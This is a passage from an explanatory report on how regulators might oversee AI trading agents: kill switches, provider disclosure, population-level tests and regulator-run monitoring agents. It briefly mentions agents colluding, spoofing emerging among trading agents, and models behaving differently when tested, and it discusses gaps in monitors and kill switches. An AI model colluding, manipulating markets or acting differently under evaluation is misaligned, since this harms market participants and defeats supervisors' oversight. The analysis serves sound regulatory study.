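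Senior officials have since become more insistent. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (reported in Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech that the Bank of England lists as "Principals and Agents". He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, which is the ability to trade without moving the price much (reported in Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

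Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the Bank still considered the use of agents limited in systemically important functions. The evidence for this includes *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the FCA. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all of finance, so they don't measure how much agents trade.

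### International bodies and the US Congress

The international bodies that coordinate financial regulation mostly publish recommendations, which are not binding until national authorities adopt them. One of these bodies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies. In 2024, it identified two possible threats to stability: AI systems trading in similar ways and dependence on a few suppliers. In June 2026, it called on financial institutions to build safeguards (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026) and opened a consultation on sound practices.

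The FSB has produced 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These are mainly steps an institution can take on its own. Even if every bank tested its own agents carefully, each might find only that its own sales were small and miss the effect of many banks selling at once.

IOSCO, the international organization of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025. The concerns it gathered included malicious use, flawed models and data, and dependence on a few outside suppliers. In its 2021 guidance, IOSCO asked regulators to require firms to make senior managers responsible for AI and to keep testing their algorithms after deployment. That guidance would apply to a team of agents, but it deals with one firm at a time.

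A December 2025 report from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, looks beyond single firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues write that AI can amplify a crisis through the use of similar models, the speed of automated decisions and excessive trust in AI. They discuss remedies including circuit breakers, capital and liquidity requirements, labels on financial products that use AI, and making those who provide or use AI share in the losses. The report comes from the board's scientific advisers, so it carries less weight than a formal ESRB recommendation, which would itself not be binding.

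U.S. House Democrats sent the SEC questions about AI trading in June 2026. Such questions create no obligations for brokers, but they can push a regulator to explain how it would apply its current rules.

### Comparing the proposals

Several proposals would help regulators see or stop behavior that spans many firms. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a module beside each model to check its behavior, and a system at each firm to collect the modules' reports and enforce the firm's policy. Agents run by the regulator would search market-wide data for collusion or instability, and independent auditors would check the other controls. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) proposes dividing markets so that a part people can run remains as a fallback.

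| Proposal | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide kill switch for agents | Stops agents at many firms at once | The exchange must know which orders come from agents |
| Disclosure of model providers | Shows how many firms depend on each provider | Doesn't show how alike the agents are |
| Population-level tests | Measure what many agents do together | Results go out of date when models or prompts change |
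| *The Agentic Regulator* | Compares trading across firms while it happens | False alarms, and shared errors among the monitors |
| Segmented markets | Keep a market that people can run | Fewer buyers and sellers in each part |

U.S. exchanges already pause all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. A kill switch that stopped only agents would let people keep trading, but it would have to recognize the agents' orders. EU exchanges require their members to mark orders that algorithms generate and to identify the algorithm, but members don't have to name the language model behind it. An order from a retail customer's agent may look like any other customer's order.

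The switch could fail to prevent a crash if it missed some agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 300 DeepSeek agents were enough to crash the price every time they read the false headline. If 1,000 such agents were trading and the switch stopped the 700 with labelled orders, the other 300 would still crash the price. The switch could also stop agents that were acting as market makers, which would remove buyers when the market most needed them.

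Disclosure of model providers is cheaper, and a regulator could use it to estimate a limit on the effective number of agents. Assume again that 20% of the variation in agents' trades that prices and values don't explain is common to all agents, and another 30% is common to agents with the same provider. With five equal providers, two randomly chosen agents share a provider 20% of the time, so their average correlation is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.26, and the effective number of agents can't exceed about 3.8. If one provider serves 80% of agents and four others serve 5% each, two agents share a provider 65% of the time, the correlation rises to about 0.40, and the limit falls to about 2.5.

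Disclosure would reveal the 65%, but finding the 20% and 30% requires tests. The regulator would also need to know the agents' risk rules, since those rules, rather than the concentration of providers, caused the market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

A population-level test would supply the missing numbers by giving many firms' agents the same situation and adding up their orders. The Bank of England has already run a similar exercise with people, in which about 50 firms reported how they would act in a market shock and then responded to one another's actions. Agents are easier to test because a supervisor can run them hundreds of times. But they may react differently to a real crash, and Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently when tested. A firm could also change a prompt the day after the test. Even so, a supervisor could find, for example, that 380 of 400 agents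 sold on an unsourced headline, which it could not learn from any one firm's records.

The monitoring agents in *The Agentic Regulator* would watch live trading, so their results would not go out of date in this way. Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with a case of spoofing that emerges among several trading agents, in which the controls isolate the harmful behavior as it happens. The case shows how the layers fit together but gives little idea of how often they would be wrong. If, for example, 10 of 10,000 trading records a day showed manipulation, and the regulator's agents caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other records, they would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. If each alarm automatically stopped a firm from trading, some firms would be left with unhedged positions.

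Like a firm's audit agent, the regulator's agents might miss the same problems as the trading agents. Fixed calculations, such as total sales by agents in the last ten minutes, would not have this weakness.

Brunnermeier doubts that closer monitoring of agents will be enough, because agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to interpret an agent's decisions in human concepts. Outsiders then could not verify what the agent is trying to achieve. The evidence on rationales does not support a claim this strong, since a supervisor can observe how an agent responds to changed inputs without understanding how it reasons. But the concern is a reason to keep some ability to trade without agents, as a backup in case the agents fail. The drawback is that splitting buyers and sellers between markets would make each market thinner on ordinary days.

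### Whether existing rules are enough

Knight Capital is a good example for supporters of technology-neutral rules. The SEC penalized the firm under the Market Access Rule, which required working controls whatever the software did, so it needed no regulation about old router code. Similarly, an EU investment firm would break RTS 6 if it connected one of the published agent designs to an exchange without adding limits outside the model, and it would not matter that a debate between language models produced the faulty orders.

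Rules written for one technology also become outdated. If a law applied only to "AI agents", a firm could argue that its fixed sequence of model calls was not an agent. Many of the Halden team's failures, such as wrong position records, repeated orders and a missing stop, already fall under investment firms' existing duties. For these failures, better enforcement would probably achieve more than another rule.

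The argument for new rules is strongest where nobody can be held responsible under the existing ones. A retail customer has no duty to test an agent, a fraud case may fail because no person intended the fraud, and 400 customers who each sell 1,200 Halden shares have done nothing wrong even if their combined sales crash the price. Stricter limits on each account might reduce the damage, but they would also restrict customers whose trades harm nobody.

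Existing laws on outside suppliers do little to address herding. EU authorities can directly oversee technology companies that are critical to the financial system, and the UK has a similar regime. Both mainly address disruption, such as a cloud service failing and taking many banks offline, but a language model can cause synchronised selling even when its service is working normally.

Supervisors could get some of the missing information without a new law. They can already demand information from the firms they regulate, so they could ask each firm which models its agents use, what makes those agents sell, and how much money the agents control. Brokers could also report how many customer accounts let agents trade without approval. They could not report which model or prompt each outside agent uses unless customers disclosed it, and getting customers to do so would probably require a new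 rule.
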